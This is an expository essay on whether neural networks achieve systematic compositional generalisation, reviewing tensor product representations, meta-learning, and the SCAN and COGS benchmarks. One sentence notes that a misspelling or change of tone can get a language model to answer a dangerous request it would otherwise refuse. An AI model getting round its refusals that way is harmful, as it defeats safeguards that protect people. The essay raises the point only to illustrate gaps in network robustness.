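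Limitivism is hard to distinguish from implementationalism. The voltages in an ordinary computer are also inexact, yet the computer still implements its program. For limitivism to be a distinct view, the deviations from perfect symbols should contribute something. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these deviations might let a network combine strict structure with fuzzy statistical knowledge, but allow that they could also be just noise.

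McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, computes for the full stop at the end. The decoder was 71 per cent accurate on the model's own vectors and 96 per cent accurate on exact tensor product representations (TPRs) fitted to those vectors, although it had never trained on the TPRs. They conclude that the decoder relies on a symbolic structure that the model's own vectors have only approximately. The result supports the claim that the vectors approximate TPRs. The deviations from TPRs made the decoder less accurate, but they may still be useful to GPT-OSS itself, which is trained to predict text rather than reconstruct sentences.

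### Are the parts really there?

In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that TPRs do not have constituents in the sense that matters. Anyone who writes "John loves the girl" also writes "John", and because that word is physically present, it can have effects of its own. A network that holds a TPR has only the sum T, and the filler vectors that went into it need not exist anywhere in the network.

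The sum doesn't determine what its parts were. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" was 1, 1 / 1, −1. We get the same matrix by binding a filler (1, 1) to a role (1, 0) and a filler (1, −1) to a role (0, 1). The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer the decomposition into cats and dogs.

Fodor and McLaughlin also repeated the complaint from 1988 that nothing in the theory makes systematicity necessary. Hadley disputes the argument and points out that, if Fodor and McLaughlin were right, it is doubtful that any network then in existence would have met the challenge.

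Smolensky replied that causes and explanations can belong to different levels. At the lower level, activities and weights cause everything that happens. At the higher level, roles and fillers explain why the network computes the function it does, without being extra causes. Guarini defends tensor product representations along the same lines in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*.

In our example, reversing the sign of every number in the second column of 1, 1 / 1, −1 gives 1, −1 / 1, 1, which encodes "dogs chase cats". This operation swaps subject and object correctly for any two fillers, without extracting either one. To explain why it always works, we have to mention the roles, because reversing the second number turns one role's vector, (1, 1), into the other's, (1, −1), and vice versa. Chalmers, in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, reports experiments in which networks also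 carried out structure-sensitive operations directly on distributed vectors, without first taking the structure apart as symbolic programs normally would.

The first objection therefore depends on a strict definition of "constituent". Whether "cats" is present as a separate object matters little for predicting if a network will handle a new sentence correctly, as long as every operation treats it as though it were. The second objection is stronger, because a TPR is only a format, and a network could use it for some role-filler pairs and not for others. But symbol systems have the same weakness, as shown by the rule that allowed only "Ann" to introduce people.

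The philosophers did not reach agreement. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, answered only part of Smolensky's 67-page reply. Around the same time, *On being systematically connectionist* noted that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that networks explained systematicity.

### Millière's third option

In a talk hosted by the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière called the 1988 dilemma a false dichotomy. He argues that modern networks can generalise to new combinations much as people do, and that studies of their internal workings suggest they do so by applying the same computations to different contents. Their representations therefore have constituent structure. Transformers use "fuzzy variable binding", in which attention links vectors by degrees, rather than joining discrete symbols as a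 classical system does.

When a transformer processes "chase" in "cats chase dogs", attention might take 90 per cent of its information about the chaser from "cats" and 10 per cent from "dogs". A classical variable cannot hold such a mixture because it has only one value at a time.

This is a good objection to the claim that there are only two kinds of system. As with limitivism, it also defeats the charge of mere implementation only if the fuzziness is useful. If attention always settled at 100 per cent and 0 per cent, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the transformer had just learned to implement variables. Millière also holds that networks can learn systematicity from data. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this and still ask why every mind is systematic.

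### Transformers with roles built in

If binding is the problem, engineers can build a binding operation into the network. In the TP-Transformer, which Imanol Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2019, each attention step also computes a role vector and multiplies it, element by element, with the information that attention has retrieved. This keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product, so the vectors do not grow. The network must still learn the roles, and training might produce role vectors that are unrelated to subjects and objects.

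In *Systematicity Emerges in Transformers when Abstract Grammatical Roles Guide Attention*, Chakravarthy, Russin and O'Reilly (2022) separated roles from fillers more strictly. In a standard transformer, each word has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key determines how much the first word attends to the second, and the second word's value is the information the first receives. All three vectors normally come from the same hidden vector, so knowledge about a particular word can affect where attention goes.

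Their transformer has two streams. The role stream produces the queries and keys, and only this stream receives information about word order. The filler stream produces the values, from which the network computes its output. No information can pass from the filler stream to the role stream, so a word's identity can influence attention only through its role.

They tested the network on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In the hardest version they used, "jump" appears in training only on its own, and the test consists of longer commands that contain it. These are the results, as average percentages of commands translated correctly:

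| Network | Role stream receives | Filler stream receives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | – | – | 0.19 |
| Two streams | Words | Words | 2.8 |
| Two streams | Words | Role labels | 0.22 |
| Two streams | Role labels | Words | 92.7 |

The second and third rows show that the best result depended on two additions as well as the two streams. One addition set weak attention to zero, and the other trained the network to predict the roles of its output. Without them, the score was 16.2 per cent and varied widely between runs.

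The experiment's main weakness is that Chakravarthy and colleagues assigned the role labels by hand. All the simple verbs, including "jump", had the same label, so the network did not have to work out that "jump" behaves like "walk", which the test normally requires. Coarser labels, such as a single one for "left" and "right", lowered the score because the role stream could no longer make distinctions that the task needed.

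Models can also do well on this test without hand-made labels. Syntactic Attention, an earlier recurrent network that also had two separate pathways but had to learn its own roles, averaged 78.4 per cent, with large differences between runs. T5-11B, a large transformer pretrained on ordinary text, reached 98.3 per cent without a separate role stream.

More recent work has built in the whole procedure. The method in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers* (2025) includes a compiler that turns a program of symbolic rules into instructions for a transformer's queries, keys and values. McCoy and colleagues describe the work as a theoretical demonstration of what transformers could achieve, using TPRs to explain how a model can learn a task from examples in its input. Because the transformer's weights are compiled rather than learned, it doesn't answer Marcus's doubt about whether training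 would find such weights. In 2023 and 2024, Paul Soulos and colleagues left more to training by building networks that learn which operations to apply to tree structures encoded as TPRs.

### Poets and coffee shops

The experiments in *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* (2021) built in much less. The networks received a story without role labels, then a question about who or what had filled a role in it. The stories followed a script for an evening at a coffee shop, with six roles: subject, friend, emcee, poet, drink and dessert. If Chris performed a poem, for example, the correct answer to the query "poet" was "Chris". Every word was a random vector of 50 numbers, so the networks could not use similarities in meaning.

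The researchers compared four recurrent networks, which read a story word by word and update a hidden vector after each word. The first was a plain recurrent network. The second, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), has gates that control what it keeps and forgets. The other two also have a separate memory. A Fast Weights network keeps a matrix that it updates with tensor products of its hidden vector, so its memory resembles a TPR whose roles and fillers nobody has specified. A differentiable neural computer (DNC) reads from and writes to a table of 128 slots.

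One experiment tested networks on pairings of roles and fillers that were held out of training. In training, each of the four roles played by people had only 750 of 1,000 possible fillers, and the test put fillers only in roles from which they had been excluded. The two networks with a separate memory answered every question correctly, and the other two did better than chance. Puebla, Martin and Doumas had earlier found that two different networks, one of them with attention, failed when the test went against the pairings seen in training.

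This is strong systematicity in Hadley's 1992 sense, but under easy conditions. All the stories had the same structure, so each role always came at the same point. A network could succeed by remembering which word came at that point, without connecting "poet" with performing. When the researchers then moved the last part of the story to the beginning, no network succeeded consistently. The training data did not show whether the order of events or the words around a name determined its role. The researchers suggest that training on shuffled stories might help.

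The two successful networks behaved differently in another experiment, in which the fillers of three roles tended to have higher numbers in every second position of their vectors, and the fillers of the other three tended to have lower ones. When the researchers blanked out the filler, the Fast Weights network produced a vector with the pattern typical of that role. When the filler was present, its answers still shifted slightly towards that pattern, but stayed close enough to the correct word to count as right. The DNC showed no such bias. The Fast Weights network is a small example of what limitivists have in mind, since it binds fillers to roles reliably while retaining some statistical knowledge about them.

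A separate memory did not help when there were too few training fillers. With six fillers per role, all four networks did better than chance on new stories about familiar fillers, but they all scored 0 per cent on stories with new fillers, because they always answered with a word from the training set. The researchers then gave every filler in every story a fresh random vector, so that no network could succeed by memorising words. The plain network still failed to answer any query consistently. The LSTM learned only the subject role, which always appeared at the same place in the story. LSTMs with many more units or extra layers reached only 25 to 30 per cent overall. The Fast Weights network and the DNC learned all six roles.

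## The view that the right training is enough

In the coffee-shop experiments, two networks with a separate memory learned all six roles once memorising words no longer helped. The third view is that even a standard network, with no built-in symbols or binding operation, will become systematic if its training requires it.

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that researchers have underestimated networks because they rarely trained them for the skill in question. For example, a network that learns one task and then another often forgets the first, and the usual training doesn't penalise this because it measures only errors on the current task. Similarly, ordinary training on sentences rewards a network for getting those sentences right but not for handling a word in a new position. Irie and Lake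 call this the problem of incentive and practice. Their remedy is meta-learning, in which a network trains on a long series of small learning problems. Each problem has its own examples to learn from and its own test questions, and the network's errors on the test questions determine how its weights change.

### A new language in every episode

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) applied this idea to systematic generalisation, using a method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). For each training episode, a program invents a small language at random, with four words that name colours and three function words that repeat or rearrange colours. The network gets 14 phrases with their meanings (the study examples) and must then work out the meanings of new phrases (the queries). Word meanings change between episodes,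 so "dax" may name a colour in one episode and tell the network to repeat a colour in another.

The examples below come from a test episode in Lake and Baroni's supplement. The network receives the phrases and their colours but not the last column.

| Word | Study examples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| dax, fep, blicket, gazzer | Each word on its own | Yellow, red, pink, green |
| wif | "dax wif": yellow yellow yellow; "blicket wif": pink pink pink | Repeat the preceding colour three times |
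| zup | "blicket zup fep": pink red pink; "fep zup dax": red yellow red | Put the first colour on both sides of the second |
| kiki | "blicket kiki fep": red pink; "dax kiki blicket": pink yellow | Swap what comes before with what comes after |

The remaining four examples combine two functions. For instance, "blicket kiki fep wif" means "red red red pink", so "wif" must apply to "fep" before "kiki" swaps the two sides. If "kiki" came first, the answer would be "red pink red pink red pink".

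The word "gazzer" appears only on its own, so every phrase that joins it to a function word is a held-out combination within this episode. One query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". Here "gazzer zup fep" gives green red green, and "dax wif" gives yellow yellow yellow. The word "kiki" puts the second group first, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green.

The transformer receives the query and all 14 study examples as one long input, with separators between them, and produces the colours of its answer one at a time. Training compares this answer with a target and adjusts the weights. An ordinary network computes y = f_θ(x), where x is the phrase, y its meaning and θ the weights, so everything it knows about "dax" has to be in θ. With MLC, the network computes

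y = f_θ(x, D),

where D is the set of study examples. D changes with every episode, while the same θ has to work for all of them. Storing a meaning for "dax" in θ would therefore be useless. What reduces the error is a general procedure for finding meanings in D and combining them. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network can pick up a new language only by reading its study examples.

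The network is small by current standards, with about 1.4 million weights. It went through a set of 100,000 episodes 50 times during training. Lake and Baroni trained several versions. The "algebraic" version always had the correct answer as its target. The main version had a typical human mistake as its target for about a fifth of the queries, because they also wanted to model how people go wrong.

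### People, trained networks and GPT-4

To compare the networks with people, Lake and Baroni used the language in the table. They had kept its combination of three functions out of training, even in versions with other words and colours. Twenty-five adults learned the functions in stages, then answered the same ten queries as the networks, with the study examples still on the screen. OpenAI's recently released GPT-4 received the examples and queries as text.

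| Learner | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7 |
| MLC, best run | 100 |
| MLC, average run | 92.9 |
| MLC, algebraic version, average run | 93.6 |
| Same kind of transformer, ordinary training on the 14 examples | 0 |
| GPT-4, examples sorted by length, all queries together | 58 |
| GPT-4, examples sorted by length, one query at a time | 39 |
| GPT-4, examples in random order, all queries together | 14 |

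The ordinary transformer's score of zero is the best evidence for the third view, because its architecture was essentially the same as the MLC model's and only the training and the input differed. Lake and Baroni had given the ordinary transformer an advantage by using the test itself to choose when to stop training. They also tried training it first on all the MLC training data, without the study examples in its input, and its accuracy did not improve.

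GPT-4's scores depended heavily on how Lake and Baroni presented the task. Adding five complete training episodes to the prompt did not help, and the best score with them was 33 per cent. These figures date from 2023 and do not show how well current models perform.

The networks also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. People sometimes translated each word into a single colour, as if "wif" were a colour word, or kept the colours in the order of the words when "kiki" should have swapped them. When Lake and Baroni sampled answers from the best MLC run instead of taking its top answer, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time, close to the human score, and made both kinds of mistake. But this is weak evidence that the network works as people do, because its training targets included those mistakes. A symbolic model built to make the same mistakes predicted people's answers about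 equally well.

For two established tests, SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni made training episodes by shuffling the meanings of words in the existing training data. On SCAN's "jump" test, the error rate fell from 99.27 per cent with ordinary training to 0.22 per cent. On COGS, which asks for the logical form of English sentences, the error rate for lexical generalisation (known words in new positions) fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent. But the method had a 100 per cent error rate both on structural generalisation, which involves new arrangements of phrases, and on commands that required longer outputs than those in training.

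### Beyond the practised episodes

Lake and Baroni explain these failures by distinguishing between a new query and a new kind of episode. The network can succeed on a query that is out of distribution relative to the study examples in its episode, such as "gazzer wif", if the whole episode resembles those in training. If the episode is out of distribution, meta-learning gives a standard network no way to handle it. The network also can't output a symbol that never appeared in training.

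Another experiment in Lake and Baroni's supplement exposed this limit. People tend to assume that a new word has a new meaning, but they hold the assumption less firmly after seeing counterexamples. They followed it in 68 per cent of their answers, while an MLC network that had not practised this task followed it in 98 per cent, whatever the counterexamples. A network trained on people's answers to the same task matched their pattern closely. Lake and Baroni conclude that a network needs optimising for the kinds of generalisation it will have to make.

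In an interview for Live Science's *In a 1st, AI neural network captures 'critical aspect of human intelligence'*, Smolensky credited the work with progress towards fully compositional networks but noted the same limit, that the model could not generalise to new types of sentence.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found failures much closer to the training data. They took the most accurate run of the algebraic version, kept the original language and study examples, and generated 100 random queries. They tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

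They examined one failure in detail, which in the table's words is the query "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The correct answer is green green green red green red. Lake and Baroni's test had included the similar "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which the network answered correctly. But the answer to that query is six greens, so a network could get it right even after mixing up the roles. When "fep" came first instead, the network was right for 46 per cent of the assignments.

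Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the study examples might have caused the failure. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, accuracy rose to 64 per cent. Some of the wrong answers would also be correct if the words were grouped differently, with zup applying to everything after it. Counting those answers as correct would raise the score to 70 per cent with the fixed order and 86 per cent with the shuffled order. The order of the examples and the ambiguity of the query therefore explain part of the failure, but not all of it.

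Accuracy also varied with the colour of the held-out word. In the original order, the network was right 62 per cent of the time when that colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. After shuffling, yellow was still the worst, at 41 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for red. The training episodes assigned colours to words at random, so nothing about the task makes yellow harder. For the question of roles and fillers, this is the most troubling result, because a network that bound every filler to its role by the same operation would not do so much worse with one colour.

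Next, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the meaning of "wif" from three repetitions to some other number. No function in training had produced fewer than two colours or more than eight. The network could not learn to produce a colour nine times or only once. It failed outside this range even when the query was identical to a study example and it only had to copy the answer.

The failure at nine repetitions may have to do with the length of the answer, since no training answer had more than eight colours. Length could also explain some of the decline in accuracy that Goodale and Mascarenhas observed between two and eight repetitions. If "wif" means eight repetitions, for example, the answer to "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif" has 11 colours. But length can't explain why the network failed at one repetition.

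Nor can it explain why new networks trained without any rules of length four did not reliably handle four repetitions, even though they had trained on shorter and longer rules. How often each length appeared in training also mattered. The original training data had more short rules than long ones, and a network trained equally often on every length from two to eight struggled to generalise at all.

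Lake and Baroni tested three trained networks on 26 rules that had never occurred in training, and all three scored above 99 per cent. This seems to conflict with the results above, but every rule had exactly eight items on its output side, a familiar length. One rule, for example, turned "dax fep blicket" into the second colour three times, the first once, the second twice, the first once and the second once. So the networks could learn new arrangements of a familiar length, which is real generalisation, but they could not learn a new number of repetitions.

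Training and test data can also overlap in ways that are easy to miss. Besides the language they used with people, Lake and Baroni tested the networks on new languages in 200 validation episodes. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that, if the names of words and colours are ignored, 179 of these episodes used a set of functions that had already occurred together in training. A network might do well on those episodes by remembering the set of functions and working out only the new names. This objection doesn't apply to the language in the table, because Lake and Baroni excluded its set of functions from training under any renaming.

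Woydt and colleagues also ran the main version ten times on every query in the validation episodes. In the three worst episodes it was right only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time. This version had learned to make human-like mistakes, which explains some of the errors but hardly a score of 41 per cent. In the worst episode, one word meant "twice" and another "three times". The only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "three times", and the network confused the two. Several other examples made it clear what the word for "three times" meant, so a careful reader could have worked out the other word.

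They attribute such errors partly to the network having to answer at once, without being able to propose a rule, check it against the study examples and revise it. Woydt and colleagues expect better results from models that can do this, and cite language models that learn to reason in steps as progress in this direction.

### How systematic people are

One answer to these critics is that people also make mistakes. The adults in Lake and Baroni's experiment got about a fifth of the queries wrong. If the standard is human performance, a network can fail some queries and still meet it.

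Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that occasional slips are compatible with a systematic ability. Someone who has had an unpleasant experience with a person named Bill may stumble over a sentence about Bill and still be able to understand such sentences. Imitating human mistakes also can't explain the failures they found, because Lake and Baroni had not trained the algebraic version to make those mistakes.

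But Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that nobody has tried the new queries on people. This matters most for "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which is long and can be read in two ways. If people also got it right only about half the time, the network's score would count as human-like. People seem less likely to do worse when the held-out colour is yellow, or to learn to repeat a colour three times and five times but not four. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not behave like this, and think that those who claim success for MLC should run the test.

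The comparison is also uneven because the participants and the network had different prior experience. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the participants had no training on thousands of similar languages. But they were adults who had been counting since childhood, whereas the network's training included numbers only as the lengths of its practice rules. Lake and Baroni note that people need years of education to master mathematics, logic and programming, so human systematicity may also depend a lot on practice.

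Irie and Lake accept that the main limit of meta-learning is its reliance on networks' ability to generalise within their training distribution. A network that has practised combining parts in one kind of problem will therefore probably not do so in a very different kind. They regard transfer between kinds of problem as an open challenge, which may require larger models and more varied practice. They also note that researchers usually have to design the training episodes by hand.

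Ordinary text may supply some of this practice without anyone designing it. A passage that introduces a new term and then uses it in a new context resembles an episode, and a language model has to predict both parts. Irie and Lake suggest that children's surroundings may likewise put pressure on them to combine new words straight away. Pre-school children, unlike infants, seem able to work out the combined effect of two visual changes. This difference could come from experience, but it could also come from maturation alone. Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model trained on episodes that resemble a child's experience in content and amount.

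A limited form of the third view is therefore well supported. Training can make a standard network generalise systematically to the kinds of novelty covered in training, although even within those kinds it may fail on cases that a small test would miss.

### A procedure inside the network

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism, so high scores alone would not satisfy them. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) looked for one in a smaller transformer that they had trained on similar episodes. The model answered 98 per cent of 2,000 held-out episodes correctly. They traced its answers to a few attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms that run side by side within a layer.

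Their findings are easiest to follow with words from the table. Suppose that the study examples include "blicket zup fep", meaning pink red pink, and the query is "gazzer zup dax". The network's procedure has three steps:

1. Some heads label each colour with the position of its word in the query. Green gets the label "first" because "gazzer" comes first, and yellow gets "third".
2. Other heads label the colours in the study example with the positions of their words there. Pink gets "first" and red gets "third".
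3. To write its answer, the network goes through pink red pink and reads off the labels "first", "third", "first". For each label it finds the colour that has the same position in the query, which gives green yellow green.

The positions act as roles and the colours as fillers. Tang and colleagues confirmed part of this with causal interventions. When they disabled the heads that pass on a word's position in the query, the later vectors no longer grouped by position.

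The steps are the same for every colour, which explains why the network can apply a function to a colour it has never seen with that function. Such a procedure could also account for Lake and Baroni's 26 new rules, because it takes the pattern from an example without needing to recognise a familiar rule. But the trained network only approximates this procedure. A written program would handle the fifth colour of an answer exactly as it handles the first. In the network, the main output head attended to the correct colour more than 90 per cent of the time for the first three colours, and then other heads partly took over.

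The circuit was found in one network, and training might produce something less orderly in another. Goodale and Mascarenhas's results with yellow suggest that the network they tested had no equally uniform procedure. Still, the circuit answers part of Marcus's doubt about learning, because it shows that ordinary weight changes can produce something close to a rule over variables.

### Symbols as a description of the task

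If training can produce systematic behaviour in neural networks, such behaviour in people is weaker evidence that their minds operate on symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the procedures and representations the system uses to approach that solution. For a bird in flight, the laws of aerodynamics belong to the computational level, while feathers and muscles help explain how the bird actually flies.

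Griffiths and colleagues hold that symbols are most useful at the computational level. In MLC, a symbolic grammar defines every language and produces the correct answers, so we can't describe what the network has learned to do without the grammar. That does not mean the network contains the grammar. Large language models also learn from the products of symbolic systems, including natural language, computer code and mathematics. Griffiths and colleagues think this training is critical to the models' abilities.

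The argument also covers productivity and fast learning. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared in no training sentence. They also cite networks that, after meta-learning, learned formal languages from a few examples. People used to cite such abilities as evidence for symbols in the mind, but they argue that this inference fails now that networks have the abilities too.

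Supporters of this view acknowledge that networks still fall short of people. A misspelling or a change of tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. This resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry that a network could have one ability but lack a closely related one. Even so, supporters think the gap is smaller than ever, partly because people also follow rules imperfectly.

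The argument does more to undermine the old evidence for symbols than to support any particular alternative. If behaviour can't show that people use symbols, it can't show that networks don't use them either. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement symbol systems. They call for more research on how networks work internally and for more demanding comparisons with people, which the untested queries from Goodale and Mascarenhas would provide.

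The amount of training also makes it harder to explain human minds this way. Language models train on trillions of words, while Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner gets roughly 10 to 100 million. Networks trained on as little data as a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

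## What tests of behaviour on new combinations show

Outsiders rarely know what a large language model was trained on, so researchers test new combinations with controlled benchmarks and generate all the training examples themselves. The networks usually start from random weights, so they have learned nothing from other text. Scores on these benchmarks have changed a great deal since 2017, often because of details that have little to do with combining parts.

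### Following commands

Lake and Baroni introduced the best-known benchmark, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command in simplified English and must write out the matching actions. For "jump around right", the correct output is RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The grammar has 13 words and six actions and generates 20,910 commands.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks of 180 different designs and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The last column gives the average score of the best design.

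| Split | Training | Test | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 per cent of all commands | The other 20 per cent | 99.8 |
| Length | Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" on its own, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3 |
| "Jump" | "Jump" on its own, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2 |

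The random split is easier than it looks. One of the networks got 54 per cent right after training on only 2 per cent of the commands, or about 420. But every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in that training set, alone or as half of a longer command, eight times on average. For commands with either word, the network only had to join two halves that were already in its training data.

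On the length split, some of the errors came from stopping too early. When Lake and Baroni made the best network continue until its answer had the right length, its score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent. Even with this help, it got 96 per cent of the commands that required 24 actions right, but only 23 per cent of those that required 48.

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" arises because training covers their outputs differently. "Walk left" becomes LTURN WALK, so a network is trained to produce LTURN in many contexts even if it never sees "turn left" in a longer command. It is trained to produce JUMP only as the complete answer to "jump". Marcus's argument about output weights implies that a network should have difficulty producing JUMP as part of a longer answer, because training lowers the score of an output in every kind of context where it never occurs.

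"Jump" was also isolated from the other commands in the network's hidden vectors. Lake and Baroni compared commands by the cosine between their vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine between "run" and "look" was 0.73. The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not learned that jumping is the same sort of thing as running.

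Lake and Baroni acknowledge that nothing in the training data showed that "jump" could be used like the other verbs, so they added some longer commands containing it. The best network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining "jump" commands right after training with eight of these, 77.8 per cent with 16, and 88.4 per cent with 32. The network did generalise, since thousands of "jump" commands remained unseen, but a learner that had the rule "do *x* twice" would not need 32 examples to apply it to one new verb.

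Although the network scored well on "turn left", it made 45 errors in a typical run, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn would have called this ability punctate, meaning that it covers some commands but not closely related ones.

### High scores without composition

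Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, showed that a network can do well on SCAN with a very simple strategy. It can go through the command phrase by phrase, writing out the actions for each, without using its earlier output. To check this, they removed the connections that feed the network's previous action back into it. They then reversed the task to create NACS, in which the network reads the actions and must write a command that would produce them.

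NACS uses the same grammar, but it requires the network to keep track of its own output. Four left turns, for example, can become "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice". Both are correct, but a network that has begun with "turn opposite left" has to remember this and add "twice". These are the results for a simple recurrent network with attention, as percentages correct:

| Network | SCAN, random | NACS, random | SCAN, "turn left" | NACS, "turn left" |
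|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 99.8 | 81.1 | 44.1 |
| Without its previous output | 100 | 61.1 | 92.0 | 18.6 |

The simplified network did better than the complete one on SCAN's "turn left" test but much worse on the reverse task. A network can therefore score perfectly on SCAN using a method that fails on a closely related task, so success on such a test is weak evidence of systematicity.

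Bastings and colleagues also set aside some training commands to decide when to stop training. One of their networks then reached 12.5 per cent on "jump", ten times Lake and Baroni's best. Lake and Baroni had also taught a translation network the sentence "I am daxy", but it correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" into French. Bastings and colleagues averaged 70.8 per cent on the same eight sentences.

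### Hedgehogs as objects

SCAN has verbs and directions but no subjects or objects. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to ordinary English. The network reads a sentence and writes its logical form, a formula that states who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the answer is:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counting from 0, and the asterisk stands for "the". The part `eat.agent(x2, x1)` means that the hedgehog did the eating, and `eat.theme(x2, x4)` means that the cake was eaten. A logical form thus explicitly shows which filler occupies which role. An answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

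The training set has 24,155 examples, and "hedgehog" appears in only one, as a subject. In testing, the network must interpret sentences where "hedgehog" is an object, either in a simple sentence like "The baby liked the hedgehog" or in an embedded clause, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog". This is one of 21 cases, each with 1,000 test sentences. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 are lexical (a known word in a new position) and three are structural (a new arrangement of phrases).

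| Case | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: subject to object | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog |
| Lexical: single word to subject | shark | A shark examined the child |
| Lexical: active to passive | The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed |
| Structural: phrase on object to phrase on subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |
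| Structural: deeper clauses | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced |

The remaining structural case is nested phrases like "in the bottle on the table". For both kinds of nesting, the training sentences have at most two levels and the test sentences have three to twelve.

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two versions of an LSTM. All three got 96 to 99 per cent of ordinary new sentences right. On the 21 special cases, the transformer averaged 35 per cent and the LSTMs 32 and 16 per cent. Almost all the correct answers were on lexical cases, and accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero. Making the transformer five times larger did not help. Giving it 100 examples of each held-out word instead of one helped only on lexical cases.

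*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) explains the difference by noting that the lexical cases amount to filling fixed templates. A network that has learned the pattern "the baby liked the …" only needs to put "hedgehog" in the gap, but it has no template for "The cake on the table burned". The difficulty remained in BART and T5, two transformers pretrained on ordinary text, which Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller tested in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022). Both models scored 0 on phrases attached to subjects and on deeper clauses, although they got more than 90 per cent of the lexical cases right.

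### Training for longer

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, published a year after COGS, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised the transformer's score from 35 to 81 per cent without a new architecture. Most of the gain came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had ended training once the error on ordinary validation sentences stopped improving. But a network soon gets nearly all of those right, after which they can't show whether it is still improving on the held-out combinations. Switching off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's own program raised the score to 65 per cent. Csordás and colleagues gained the rest by changing the learning rate, the relative size of the word and position vectors, and a setting that discourages overconfident answers.

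The original figure was also unstable. Changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights, from 1 to 2 lowered the score to 2.5 per cent. Every version scored close to 100 per cent on ordinary test sentences, so a developer who looked only at those could not have told the good versions from the bad ones.

The new score still included a complete failure on new structures. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) breaks the score down by case, with 95 per cent on the lexical cases and 0 on each of the structural ones. Since 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a network can reach 86 per cent without interpreting any new structure. The improvement in the average therefore came from fitting words into familiar templates.

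Csordás and colleagues found similar effects on PCFG SET, a benchmark that Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues presented in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). Each input names a series of operations and then a list of items, so that "reverse copy A B C" becomes "C B A". One test uses pairs of operations that never appear next to each other in training. Another uses inputs with nine or more operations, while training inputs have at most eight. A standard transformer's accuracy rose from 72 to 87 per cent on new pairs and from 50 to 65 per cent on longer series when it was trained for about nine times as many passes through the data.

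Two changes to the architecture then raised these scores to 96 and 85 per cent. One was to use the same weights in every layer. If each layer has its own weights and learns only the operations that come up at its stage, the network can't apply them in a different order. The other was to encode the distance between two words instead of each word's position in the sequence, because the later positions in a long sequence never occur in training.

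SCAN's length split turned out to test performance on both longer commands and new combinations of words, and the same two changes fixed only the failure on length. When training included commands of up to 26 actions, the modified transformer got every longer command right, compared with 21 per cent without relative positions. With the original limit of 22 actions, it got only 20 per cent right, because that split also leaves some combinations of words out of training entirely, and 80 per cent of the test commands contain them.

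### The same meaning in another notation

COGS measures whether a network writes a certain formula, and many different formulas can express the same meaning. Wu and colleagues changed the formulas, left the meanings alone and trained the networks again. This is how the answer for "Olivia drew a fox" would look in the old and the new notation:

- COGS: `draw.agent(x_1, Olivia) AND draw.theme(x_1, x_3) AND fox(x_3)`
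- ReCOGS: `Olivia(8); fox(30); draw(17) AND agent(17, 8) AND theme(17, 30)`

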